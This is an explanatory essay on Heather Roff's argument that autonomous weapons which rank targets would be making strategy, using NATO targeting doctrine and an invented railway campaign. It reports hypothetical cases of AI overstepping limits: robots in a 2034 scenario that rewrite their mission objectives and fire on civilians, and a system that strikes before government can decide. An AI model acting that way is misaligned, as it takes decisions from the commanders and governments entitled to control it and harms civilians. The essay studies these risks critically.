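# The Strategic Robot Problem: Heather Roff on autonomous weapons and strategic judgment

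## How do militaries decide what to attack?

The strategic robot problem is an argument about autonomous weapons that the political theorist Heather Roff published in 2014 in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Roff argues, roughly, that a weapon able to generate its own targets would be doing strategy, which is the job of commanders and governments. Whether she is right depends a good deal on how armed forces choose their targets, a process that usually involves much more than a pilot seeing something and shooting at it.

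The US Department of Defense adopted its definition of autonomous weapons in November 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 version expressly covers weapons that an operator can watch and override, so long as the weapons can pick and attack targets without further input. The full wording is in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). On June 5, 2026, the president ordered another update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Governments have no agreed definition for use in international talks, and the American one depends on what the operator does rather than on how sophisticated the machine is, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out. It therefore arguably covers some old equipment, such as the Phalanx,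 a gun that the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980 and that can find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. However, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classes the Phalanx as merely automatic.

Much of the debate between 2012 and 2014 followed that report. Its main charge was that machines could not obey two rules of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch argued that a soldier can tell a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy only by understanding what the person intends, which a robot could not do. Roboticists had proposed fixes, from algorithms that would analyse combat situations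 numerically to artificial intelligence that would mimic human thought. Others doubted that a machine had to pass this test at all. The lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher, quoted in Roorda's *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015), suggested that even a weapon quite bad at telling civilians from soldiers might satisfy the rule of distinction in some situations, presumably where few civilians are present.

Two other worries were whether it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill, and who would answer for an unlawful killing. Human Rights Watch noted that nobody can punish a robot, and thought it difficult and arguably unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable.

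Nearly all of this concerns the moment when a weapon encounters a possible target. Soldiers call this the tactical level of war, where forces fight individual engagements, such as a squadron bombing a bridge. Above it is the operational level, where a commander plans a campaign and decides which bridges matter and when. At the strategic level, political leaders and their senior military advisers decide what the war is for and how to pursue it. Decisions at all three levels normally go into choosing a target before anyone fires at it.

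### The Council and the target sets

NATO is a convenient example because its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) is public. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) describes how targeting works in practice, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than fifty targeteers, intelligence officers, legal advisers and other practitioners. Roorda and Ekelhof both use the targeting process to argue that autonomy need not take control away from humans. Roorda writes "goal" where NATO writes "objective" for what a commander wants to achieve, because lawyers already use "military objective" for something that may legally be attacked.

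Before any targeting begins, the North Atlantic Council, made up of representatives of the member governments, must give the military its goals, the end state it wants and the limits it imposes, including how much incidental civilian harm it will permit. The Council also approves target sets, which are broad classes of targets. NATO lists 24 examples for a war against a state, among them air defences, electric power, transport, the petroleum industry, and military supply and storage. The list also includes the general public, religious leaders and friendly media, because NATO counts information campaigns as a way of engaging a target. Approving a set does not make it lawful to bomb the civilians in it.

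Officers draft the target sets. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe selects them together with the commander who will run the campaign, the Military Committee (NATO's senior military body) endorses them, and the Council approves them. If the campaign commander later wants to strike a target outside the approved sets, the request must go back up the chain to the Council, however sure the commander is that the strike would help. This is an example of civilian control, the authority of political leaders over the armed forces, including over the ends and limits of a war.

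In an invented campaign, an enemy army has crossed a border and halted. Its forward brigades depend on one electrified railway for supplies, and allied reinforcements need ten days to arrive. The Council wants to restore the border without widening the war. It approves two target sets, transport and military supply, but leaves out electric power because the governments do not want to black out enemy cities. To delay the enemy's resupply, the planners first consider attacking a power station that feeds both the railway and a city of 300,000 people, a rail bridge over a wide river, and an army fuel depot in open country.

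### The six phases

NATO divides the work that follows into six phases. According to Ekelhof, these phases overlap in practice, and work moves back and forth between them, although they look sequential.

| Phase | What comes out of it | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Goals and guidance | A targeting annex to the campaign plan | The joint force commander, within the Council's guidance |
| 2. Target development | Validated targets, some with restrictions, and a no-strike list | A validation board under the commander or a delegate |
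| 3. Capability analysis | A draft ranked list, with suitable weapons and expected civilian harm | Nobody yet: the staff recommend |
| 4. Assignment | The approved, ranked target list | The commander, or a higher authority for sensitive targets |
| 5. Execution | Orders and attacks | The air, land, naval and special-operations commanders and their units |
| 6. Assessment | Advice to strike again, stop or try something else | The commander |

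A bomber crew can't act on a goal like "restore the border". In phase 1, the joint force commander, who runs the campaign across all the services, turns it into an objective that staff can measure, such as keeping the forward brigades below half their usual supplies for ten days. Every later choice of target should follow from that objective. Ekelhof quotes US Air Force doctrine, which warns that when people absorbed in the daily routine lose sight of the objective, the work can decay into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

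In phase 2, target development, analysts study the enemy's supply as a system and look for the part whose failure would hurt the rest. In this case, they find that the bridge would take three weeks to repair and that heavy trains have no other crossing within a hundred kilometres. The depot matters because it fuels the trucks that would take over from the trains. Cutting the power would stop the electric locomotives, but the enemy also has diesels, so the gain is smaller than it looked.

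Ekelhof found that proper analysis of this kind can take many months, and that allies are reluctant to do it on other countries in peacetime. NATO could therefore run out of prepared targets in the first days or weeks of a war. The analysis is also easy to get wrong. In Ekelhof's example, striking an oil refinery at the wrong point might start a fire that endangers the population and ruins a plant the victors may end up paying for.

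Each candidate then goes before the validation board, where operations, intelligence and legal staff check that it serves the commander's goals and that attacking it would be lawful. For objects, the legal test is in article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it, in whole or in part, would offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The test is also customary law and binds states that never ratified the protocol, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives*.

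The depot passes easily. The bridge passes because army trains use it, even though passenger trains do too. It would no longer pass if the enemy abandoned the line with no plans to return, because attacking it would then offer no definite advantage. The power station is harder to judge because it powers military trains, but the advantage of attacking it is modest and a city depends on it. Even a target that clearly passes must also satisfy proportionality. Roorda notes that where several objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

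NATO members disagree about what to presume when it is unclear whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action. NATO doctrine is to presume that it is not. The United States entered a formal reservation on this point, denying that customary law contains any such presumption.

The targets that remain go on target lists, which name specific objects, while a target set names only a class of objects. The bridge goes on the restricted list, with the condition that it can't be attacked while a passenger train is near. The city's hospital goes on the no-strike list. The power station goes on no list because it falls outside the sets that the Council approved.

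In phase 3, specialists work out which weapons, and how many, would bring down a span of the bridge, and they estimate the civilian harm from each option. They also consider methods that cause no physical damage, such as interfering with the railway's signals. NATO leaves it to the commander to judge whether the estimated harm would be excessive.

The commander makes the decision in phase 4. A board with legal and political advisers and national representatives reviews the draft, and the commander approves a ranked list of targets (bridge first, depot second). That list is a formal order to the air, land and naval commands to engage them. Each member state can still veto the use of its own forces for a particular strike. Roorda adds that weapons are scarce, so it is not uncommon for staffs to pick targets to suit the weapons they have.

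Signing the list has legal consequences. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that an unlawful attack may be a war crime. A commander who orders one can be held legally responsible for the order. Under command responsibility, a commander who gave no criminal order can still be liable for subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and could have prevented or punished.

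Ekelhof observes that people arguing about autonomous weapons usually have phase 5 in mind. The air unit assigned to attack the bridge repeats the earlier steps on a smaller scale, settling the time of day, the direction of attack and where the fragments will fly. The crew should call off the strike if the target turns out not to be military or if the likely civilian harm looks excessive.

Attacking the bridge and the depot is deliberate targeting. The staff know that they exist, have developed and validated them as targets, and have either scheduled the attack or hold it ready on call. On the second day, a drone finds forty fuel trucks under some trees. Nobody planned for them, so going after them is dynamic targeting, in which the staff find, check and approve a target within the current period of operations, usually 24 hours, and divert aircraft to it. This is faster, but someone with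 the power to approve engagements must still say yes, and the trucks must still fall within a set of targets that the Council has approved. Units that come under attack, however, can shoot back without seeking approval each time.

In phase 6 the staff try to find out whether the attacks worked, which they can't judge from a photograph of a broken bridge. The bridge is down and the depot has burned, but on the fourth day the forward brigades still receive two thirds of their usual supplies, because trains unload at the riverbank and ferries carry the cargo across. The commander can add the ferry landings to the target list, since they count as transport. The power station, however, now looks like a much better target than it did in phase 2. Most of the enemy's diesel locomotives are stranded beyond the broken bridge, so cutting the power would stop nearly every train well short of the river.

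The commander cannot order that strike and has to send a request through the Supreme Allied Commander to the Council. Besides the effect on the trains, the governments have to consider what a blackout would do to the people of the city, whether every ally would stay in the coalition, and whether the enemy would retaliate by cutting off power elsewhere. They may well refuse. The commander then has to find another way to cause the delay, or tell them that ten days is not possible within the limits they have set.

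## Why does Roff think an autonomous weapon would have to make strategy?

In the railway campaign, analysts, lawyers, a commander and finally a council of governments all had a say in whether to attack the power station. Roff (2014), in *The Strategic Robot Problem*, asks what happens to that arrangement if a machine picks the targets. She thought the debate of the time concentrated on whether robots could spare civilians and neglected how armed forces come to have targets in the first place. With two connecting steps filled in, her argument runs as follows:

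1. An attack on an object is lawful only if the object is a military objective.
2. Armed forces work out what their military objectives are, and so what they might attack, through a targeting process.
3. Making target lists through that process is inherently strategic.
4. A machine that makes the lists is therefore doing a commander's work.
5. Handing this work to a machine undermines command and control (the chain of authority through which commanders direct their forces) and makes the humans redundant.
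6. So there are prudential and moral reasons to be cautious about giving weapons more autonomy.

Roff states most of this explicitly. The opening point of law and the inference about the commander's work are reconstructions of her reasoning, but the argument seems to depend on them.

Whether list-making is strategic is a conceptual question that no field trial could settle. If it is strategic, a machine that makes lists is doing strategic work, more or less by definition. Roff's claims that command would be damaged and humans made redundant are largely predictions about how officers will behave once the software exists, so they could turn out false even if Roff is right about what strategy is.

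The argument also assumes that somebody will build a weapon that makes target lists, although this prediction is not in the list. Many autonomous weapons don't make target lists. *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?* (Hilliker, 2010), a US Navy officer's paper for the Naval War College, describes the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for air-defence radars and dives into them. Before launch, people tell it where to look and what type of target to destroy. The Harpy picks the individual radar, but people have already decided that radars in that area are worth attacking.

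In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality*, Roff (2015) uses "autonomous weapons" to mean armed systems that can learn and adapt to changing circumstances as well as make their own firing decisions. This definition is much narrower than the Pentagon's and would exclude the Phalanx. She expected armed forces to want such machines. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, she described a push for systems that can change their plans while deployed and take on "more things and vaguer tasks".

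A weapon might have to make strategy if its task is vague, because the vaguer the task, the more of the targeting process has to happen inside the weapon. A drone ordered to destroy radars in one valley needs a good radar detector. If it were instead ordered to keep the enemy's forward brigades below half their usual supplies for ten days, it would have to notice the ferries on the fourth day and work out that the landings now matter. Eventually it would get to the power station, which the Council had deliberately left out.

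Roff does not always distinguish between these cases. In *Autonomous weapons*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Roff (2015) points out that a human chooses where a precision bomb lands, whereas autonomous weapons would choose their own targets. "The very choice of target is the issue," she writes. But the Harpy also chooses its own target, in a sense, and it makes little or no strategy. Her 2014 argument applies to weapons that decide what is worth attacking, so it covers autonomous weapons in general only if they are all developing into weapons of that kind.

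### The strategic corporal

Soldiers already called some very junior decisions strategic, but in a different sense from Roff's. In January 1999 General Charles Krulak, then head of the US Marine Corps, published a story about a Corporal Hernandez, who leads a squad handing out aid in a failed African state while peacekeeping and fighting go on a few blocks away. Cameras are everywhere, so what the corporal does in one street can help or wreck the whole mission. Franklin Annis, a National Guard officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, explains that Krulak meant the "strategic corporal" as an argument for training junior leaders well and trusting them. Later, especially after American soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the phrase became a warning about blunders and a reason for commanders to watch their subordinates closely.

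Hilliker applies the warning to robots, calling an armed autonomous robot "a new breed of corporal". One will eventually kill the wrong person, and enemy propagandists and reporters will rush to publicize it. Hilliker therefore argues that planners should use such robots only when saving their own soldiers' lives matters more than avoiding that kind of setback.

Hilliker's robot makes a tactical decision that has strategic effects. Roff worries about a robot that would make a strategic decision itself, even if every attack went perfectly and the press never found out. Better sensors and fewer mistakes would address much of Hilliker's concern, but they wouldn't help with Roff's problem and might make it worse, since commanders are likely to hand more of their work to a machine that performs well.

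The U.S. Marine Corps' doctrine manual *MCDP 1-1 Strategy* accepts that "one single Marine" can have a powerful political impact, but it describes Marines in general as *executing* strategy. It approaches strategy itself through the question "How do military means relate to political ends?" Roff's argument requires target lists to be part of the answer.

### Is ranking targets strategy?

Roff's claim looks easier to establish than it is because she writes of "how militaries actually create military objectives, and thus identify potential targets". If "objectives" here means a commander's goals, a machine that created them would obviously be making strategy. If it means military objectives in the legal sense, finding them looks more like analysis. A fair test of her claim is therefore the case that is harder for her, where humans set the goal and the machine only has to identify which targets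 would best achieve it.

In another version of the railway campaign, the enemy has no diesel locomotives, and the Council has approved electric power as a target set. The commander wants to delay the enemy's resupply and asks for a ranked list of targets. Analysts expect an attack on the power station to delay resupply by 10 days and kill 40 civilians, mostly through the blackout. They expect an attack on the bridge to delay it by 6 days and kill 4 civilians, and an attack on the fuel depot to delay it by 3 days and kill none.

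To rank them, the machine needs some way of trading delay against deaths. A simple one is to score each target as

score = days of delay − *w* × expected civilian deaths

where *w* is the number of days of delay that one would give up to avoid one expected death. Everything then depends on *w*:

| Target | Score | *w* = 0.05 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power station | 10 − 40*w* | **8** | −10 | −30 |
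| Bridge | 6 − 4*w* | 5.8 | **4** | 2 |
| Fuel depot | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

The station and the bridge tie when 10 − 40*w* = 6 − 4*w*, so *w* = 4/36, or about 0.11. The bridge and the depot tie when 6 − 4*w* = 3, so *w* = 0.75. The station therefore comes first for anyone who would give up less than about 2 hours 40 minutes of delay to avoid one death. The bridge comes first for anyone who would give up between that and 18 hours, and the depot comes first for anyone who would give up more than 18 hours.

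Better analysis would improve the estimates of delay and deaths, but it would not help anyone set *w*, which depends on what the war is for. Suppose the timetable and the locomotives are the same in two wars. In the first, the allied reinforcements need the full ten days and the country will fall without them, so a day of delay is worth a great deal. In the second, the governments want to push the enemy back over the border and then negotiate. Forty dead civilians may hurt that aim more than the delay helps it, because the enemy could harden its position and an ally could leave.

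The law can rule out some targets, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining ones to attack. Proportionality might rule out the station, if forty deaths would be excessive for ten days of delay. The choice between the bridge and the depot would remain, and it depends on whether *w* is above or below 0.75. The rule that an attacker must pick the less harmful of two targets doesn't settle it either, because that rule applies where the targets offer a similar advantage, and here one offers six days of delay and the other three.

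The formula is crude. It treats the tenth day as worth no more than the first, and it leaves out retaliation and the suffering caused by a blackout that kills nobody. But deciding what to leave out is the same sort of judgment. A machine's choices also imply a *w*, even if nobody entered one. If it puts the bridge first, it is acting as though *w* were between 0.11 and 0.75. A system that learned from the target lists of an earlier war would presumably pick up the trade-offs of that war, which may have had quite different aims.

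This supports much of Roff's claim, though "inherently" seems too strong. If striking the depot caused seven days of delay and still no deaths, it would beat the bridge at any *w* of zero or more, and choosing between them would require no view about the war. Ranking targets involves strategic judgment when the more useful target is also the more harmful one, which must be common in wars fought near cities. Even then, the judgment is strategic only in the Marine Corps' sense of relating means to ends. In the chain of command, it happens at the operational level, because under NATO's procedure the campaign commander signs the target list. The obvious objection is that a government could choose *w* itself and leave the arithmetic to the machine.

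Roff has also doubted that machines could make such judgments well. In 2015 Roff cited three pages of the earlier article to support the view that weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes judgment that these systems can't learn or be programmed to exercise. The same year, Roff wrote that the assumption that autonomous weapons would someday surpass humans at battlefield decisions "has no grounds in reality". That prediction looks much riskier now. The problem of *w* doesn't depend on it, because however good the software gets, it can't find the right *w* in the data. Even someone who thinks there is a morally correct value might want a government to choose it.

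### What happens to command

This would undermine command even if the machine only does what the staff did before, partly because an approved target list is itself an order. If software writes the list and nobody seriously reviews it, officers are carrying out an order that no superior could explain to them. If the weapon both makes the list and carries out the attacks, there may be no chance for anyone to object.

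The claim about redundancy is bolder. Staffs prepare targets slowly by hand, which gives a motive for replacing them. A staff that received hundreds of machine-made targets a day would have to slow the machine down or approve its suggestions with little scrutiny, and in the second case the commander's signature would add very little. But people would still set the campaign's goals and approve the target sets. "Redundant" therefore describes the analysts and the validation board better than the Council, unless the machine's tasks become so vague that it chooses the target sets as well.

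Roff also argues that autonomous weapons would make the legal side of command unworkable. *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots* describes a hypothetical war in 2034. The United States has fully autonomous lethal robots on land, at sea and in the air, and sends them into their first large-scale assault. Several of them rewrite their mission objectives and start firing on civilians and on the few friendly troops still on the ground. After the war, international observers call for war crimes tribunals, which raises the question of whom to try.

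According to Roff, roboticists would hold the commanding officer responsible for a robot's breaches of the rules of fighting, because somebody gave the robots permission to act. She replies that command responsibility requires at least knowledge and control. She argues that the way learning machines are programmed makes them impossible to control, so neither condition is met. She concludes that legal responsibility for such breaches would disappear from the battlefield.

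Roff rejects the idea of saving command responsibility through strict liability, which would hold commanders liable whether or not they were at fault. She thinks this would destroy the doctrine. The reason is clearer in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper she wrote with Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 for a UN meeting in April 2016. Command responsibility for negligence punishes people only for failing to use the control they had. Strict liability would drop that test by punishing them for the acts of something outside their control.

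The argument here depends heavily on the 2034 story, which stipulates robots that nobody can control and passes over the decision to launch them. If tests had shown that the robots could rewrite their own missions, sending them into an area full of civilians looks like a serious wrong by the person who sent them, whatever one says about the robots. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, takes roughly the same view of responsibility. It argues that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons, and that AI can leave an audit trail that makes it easier to hold commanders to account.

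An audit trail helps with only half of Roff's problem. Once the logs show why one robot went wrong, the next commander should know that it could happen again, but the logs don't give anyone the power to stop the machine. The law on the decision to launch also has a gap. Some writers think a court could find the commander reckless at most, and Roff and Moyes note that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities.

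The briefing paper's position is softer. It reports Roff's suggestion that, for the near term, the law might treat advanced autonomous weapons like the marine mammals that navies use to find mines and divers. A handler who fails to train or care for the animal properly is guilty of dereliction of duty. The paper also lists strict liability among the existing legal ideas that states could build on.

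### Going to war, and who decides

In her 2015 paper, Roff asks instead whether a state may go to war at all if it plans to fight with autonomous weapons. She argues that it may not, even in self-defense against an unjust aggressor. Just war theory requires that a war's relevant benefits at least match its harms, and Roff insists on counting both over every round of the conflict, where most people would stop after a bloodless first one. She argues that killing by machine would make the enemy bitter and a settlement less likely, citing the resentment that American drones caused in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. She also argues that it would start an arms race. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, rejects both points, arguing that any lopsided war breeds resentment and that cheap weapons lead to more wars only if governments stop treating war as a last resort. Phillips expects oversight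 in large democracies to prevent that, which is optimistic. Still, Roff calls her own arguments conjectural, and we may not learn much from drone strikes on militants about a country repelling an invasion. Her argument doesn't depend on the one about strategy, since it would apply even if humans had chosen every target.

Phillips thinks the real problem is authority. Suppose a state leaves an autonomous system on watch in peacetime. The system detects an armed group preparing an attack, calculates that diplomacy will not work, and strikes before anyone in government can respond. Phillips asks, "Who went to war here?" The citizens in whose name the system fought had no chance to veto the war. Phillips considers the reply that the state authorised the system in advance, and leaves open whether to keep the rule that only a proper authority may start a war.

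The threat to civilian control is better treated as an implication of Roff's premises, since she does not mention civilian control in the abstract of the 2014 article, which refers to "existing command and control structures". If ranking targets means choosing *w*, and *w* depends on what the war is for, then a machine that ranks targets is settling a small part of a question that belongs to political leaders.

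How much this matters depends on how much the machine decides. NATO already lets a general choose *w* within limits, and few people would call that a breach of civilian control. But the general can explain to the Council why the bridge came first, and the Council can replace the general. The original campaign is the more serious case. The power station lay outside the approved target sets, so the commander had to ask before attacking it, and the governments could refuse. A weapon that calculated that the station was now the best target, and had no instruction to ask first, would attack it.

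## Can humans keep the strategy and leave only the attack to machines?

People could keep setting the goals and writing the target lists, and leave machines only to find and hit the listed targets. A weapon built this way would not attack the power station without human approval. If this division of labour is stable, Roff's argument counts against one bad design but is a weak objection to autonomous weapons in general.

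Two authors respond directly to Roff's article, both in footnotes. Roorda denies that anyone will build a machine that is in charge of targeting, but does not dispute that such a machine would be doing a commander's work. Roorda reads the article as speculation about machines that run the whole process, "from formulating goals to deciding when and where to launch", and calls the idea "very disturbing, but fortunately also very unrealistic", since states have no compelling reason to develop weapons they cannot control.

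This makes Roff's machine more extreme than her argument requires. The argument still applies if people set the goal and software only ranks the targets. No person would then have decided that a bridge mattered more than a depot, even though no government had chosen to give up control of a weapon. States may well avoid weapons they cannot control, but they might still use software that finds targets faster than their staffs can.

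The other footnote is in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, by Wood, a philosopher at Ghent University. It places Roff's article among critiques "focused on more nuanced aspects of command and control or asymmetric warfare", rather than principled objections such as the claim that a machine violates the dignity of the people it targets. This seems mostly right, because Roff's 2014 argument doesn't forbid a machine to destroy a bridge that people have chosen. The question of who may decide a war's purpose is surely one of principle too, at least in a democracy. But a better arrangement of command could in theory answer Roff's objection, even though no arrangement would satisfy someone who thinks that machines must never kill.

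### Deciding before the launch

Roorda offers an arrangement in which humans keep the strategy and machines only carry out the attack. Every use of force has a last moment when people can still affect the outcome. For a sniper, it is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that can take new instructions in flight, it is when the time to send them runs out. For a machine programmed to find and destroy tanks in a certain area, it is the launch, no matter how much later the machine fires.

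Whoever lets that moment pass has to know the situation, how the weapon behaves, what could change before it strikes, how good the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If in doubt, that person can shrink the area, shorten the mission, restrict the weapon to targets that look nothing like civilian objects, or cancel the attack. On this reading of the law of war, the rules concern the effects of a person's decision to attack, so they don't require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians.

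That is a good answer to Human Rights Watch's complaint that robots could not obey the law. It answers Roff less well, because it assumes that people did the earlier work of choosing targets. Roorda gives one reason to expect commanders to stay cautious. The more sophisticated a weapon is, the less they may understand how it would respond to the unexpected, and the more tightly they may restrict it. But this caution probably weakens with time, because commanders who have watched a system perform well for a year may loosen the restrictions without understanding it any better.

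When people decide to launch, it may also be too early to make some of the judgments that the law requires. People who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, argues that this duty concerns the particular object that the weapon is about to hit. Agreeing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't settle whether an object detected by the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. If the weapon searches for launchers by itself, the particular target isn't yet known when the weapon is launched, so nobody can finish verifying it or judging whether the civilian harm would be excessive.

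The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the Geneva Conventions, wants people to make all these legal judgments. As Sari describes its position, the person who activates the weapon must be able to assess in advance every strike it might make. The Red Cross therefore calls for limits on the weapon's area of operation, how long it is active and the types of target it can strike. Sari replies that if machines may never make a legal assessment, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which neither the Red Cross nor most governments believe. Sari would let a machine verify targets if it can meet the standard the law sets for people. Where a person could feasibly do it better, the law would generally still require a person to do it.

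The dilemma seems slightly overstated, because the duty is only to do what is feasible. Someone who sends the weapon over desert where reconnaissance has found nothing but launchers has arguably met that duty before launch. If the weapon is sent over a busy road, Sari seems right that something important remains to be settled after launch.

For Roff's argument, it matters what the machine is deciding. A machine could tell a launcher from a lorry without making a strategic judgment, because the correct answer doesn't depend on what the war is for. Choosing between two launchers, one of them next to a school, is more like ranking targets.

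### Control spread across a staff

Ekelhof's article is about autonomy in targeting generally, but it counts against Roff's claim that machines would undermine command and make people redundant. Many people at several levels share control over targeting, and software changes what they do without necessarily removing them. Much of the work it could take over is dull. In 2018, handling the video from a single drone took at least three people. Analysts spent 80% of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets, and only 10 to 15% of the data got processed. Analysts freed from these chores could spend more time considering what an attack is supposed to achieve.

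This is a fair reply to the word "redundant", but a weaker one to the claim about command. Ekelhof's practitioners worked in staffs that still did most of this by hand, so we can infer little about whether they would keep control once they stopped doing so. Ekelhof also expected armed forces to want software for analysing enemy systems, which is how the bridge was chosen in the railway campaign. No military software did this at the time. Such software would have to recommend ways of attacking the enemy that serve the commander's goals, or help a person do so, which would make it close to the machine in Roff's argument.

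The same article contains a warning that supports Roff. In a long chain of decisions, each decision limits the later ones. Software that determines which images an analyst sees, or labels a figure in them as a combatant, may matter more than the weapon that eventually fires. A commander can personally approve every target and still be choosing from a selection that software has narrowed. Ekelhof therefore wants the debate to be about autonomous targeting instead of autonomous weapons. If Ekelhof is right, Roff's argument also applies to software that doesn't control a weapon.

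Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, makes a similar point by sorting the machines into three kinds. A munition such as the Harpy attacks a type of target that a person has picked. A platform, such as a drone that could search for insurgents and fire at them, would make more of the decision. A planning system would replace a commander and staff. It would estimate the chance of winning, plan the operation and direct people or robots to carry out the attacks.

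Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked for the Pentagon, thought that munitions raised few new ethical problems and that platforms needed more care. Planning systems, he wrote, would create "a real and significant risk of moral offloading", because people might stop feeling responsible for the casualties of war. So he accepted something like Roff's conclusion for planning systems but denied that it extends to every autonomous weapon. In 2016 he also thought that planning systems were far beyond existing technology and that people would be unlikely to give up so much control, but his distinction doesn't depend on either judgment.

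Horowitz also imagines a machine that designs the battle plan while human soldiers select and engage the targets on the ground. He asks whether this would be less troubling than a drone that hunts insurgents on its own, but leaves the question open. On Roff's argument, the machine-made battle plan should be more troubling in at least one way, because the machine has taken the general's job. A rule that only required a human to fire every weapon would permit it.

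### Who answers for the result

Horowitz and Roorda have also replied to Roff's worry that nobody would be responsible for a robot's crimes. Horowitz suggests holding commanders accountable for a robot much as they are for a unit of soldiers. He concedes that this may be unfair when the robot malfunctions through no fault of the commander, but it would give commanders a strong reason to use only machines in which they have high confidence. He also points out that existing weapons leave gaps in responsibility. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft, and no individual was held accountable for the malfunction. Roorda similarly thinks the problem is not unique to autonomous weapons, and that anyone worried about it should look at criminal law and at whether states accept the jurisdiction of international courts.

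The incentive Horowitz describes is real, but it faces the same objection as strict liability. More importantly, these arguments all concern crimes. Suppose software ranks the power station first, a commander approves the target, and the strike is lawful. Forty people may have died for a delay that the government would not have thought worth their deaths, and a court would have no crime to try.

Part of the disagreement is over whether the weapon is an agent or a tool. Wood quotes Roff in 2013 calling autonomous weapons "not simply weapons but a class of combatants", and complains that such language confuses the rules for weapons with the rules for soldiers. By 2016 she had moved towards seeing them as tools. Roff and Moyes trace many of the questions about accountability to treating these weapons as agents, and argue that if they are tools, existing law offers a way to hold their users responsible.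 In a 2019 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Roff said researchers should stop wondering whether AI will ever be a moral agent and work on making it "morally safe, right, correct, justifiable".

This is a small problem for the 2014 argument, because a tool can't make strategy. But the argument still works if it is reworded to say that the people who use the tool could end up carrying out a strategy that none of them chose.

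### What Roff came to ask for

Moyes coined the phrase "meaningful human control", and Roff helped define it. The concept assumes that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that pressing a button whenever a computer recommends it, with no real understanding, is not control. Roff and Moyes say that control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and users who understand the outcome they want, the machine, and the place where it will operate. It also requires that someone can act or intervene in time, and that someone is answerable afterwards.

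Roff and Moyes come close to rejecting outright the idea of keeping the strategy and delegating the attack. They argue that people must exercise control at the tactical level too, not only at the strategic or operational level, and that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next until a person orders it to. Their reasons are that the law addresses those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and that commanders can predict less about an attack the further it spreads in space and time. They worry that autonomy will stretch the word "attack" to cover more and more, and they admit that the law doesn't define how large a single attack can be.

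Such a rule would stop a weapon from proceeding on its own from the bridge to the ferry landings and then to the power station. It would not obviously stop software from writing the target list, so long as people ordered each attack separately. The requirement that users understand the outcome they want helps a little, but an officer can understand why a target is on the list without having helped decide that it was worth attacking. Roff's 2014 argument covers that case better than the 2016 paper does.

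In a later Carnegie Council interview, Roff complains that many people think meaningful human control requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the machine's cycle of decisions, which she says it never did. She would rather ask what the system is for, where the person fits into it, and how much attention and information that person needs. This is compatible with the 2016 paper, since one order can cover an attack that involves several shots at several objects. She also thinks her standard largely overlaps with the Pentagon's "appropriate human judgment", though hers emphasizes what happens before and after the fighting more.

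By then Roff had been the primary author of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. She doubted that autonomous weapons were new and traced them to the Second World War, when the Allies combined radar, a computer and shells with proximity fuses to shoot down German V-1 flying bombs. Because so many weapons now rely on sensors and databases, she asked what a ban would prohibit. She sounded at least as worried about officials who buy AI from technology companies without knowing what questions to ask.

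### Carrying out a list and making one

In Sari's account of target selection, a weapon sent against one specific target that people have chosen doesn't select anything. The draft text in the UN talks, as of June 2026, doesn't count it as an autonomous weapon. A weapon that ran the entire targeting process would need something like the computing power and intelligence of a headquarters, which Sari considers unrealistic for now. The weapons most relevant to the question fall between these two. Like the Harpy, they find and attack members of a category that people have chosen.

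That is mostly carrying out a list, because matching an object to a description requires no view about the war. But Sari notes that such a weapon may also have to prioritise when it finds several matches. Suppose a drone with two missiles is looking for fuel trucks and finds five. The two largest are parked beside a farmhouse, and the three smaller ones are in an empty field. To choose, the drone needs some way of weighing fuel against lives, just as the software did when it ranked the power station against the bridge, so it is ranking targets itself within the list humans gave it.

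People can prevent this with a stricter order, such as to ignore any truck within 300 metres of a building and attack the nearest of the rest. They then make the trade-off themselves, but the two largest trucks get away, along with any others whose drivers learn to park near houses.

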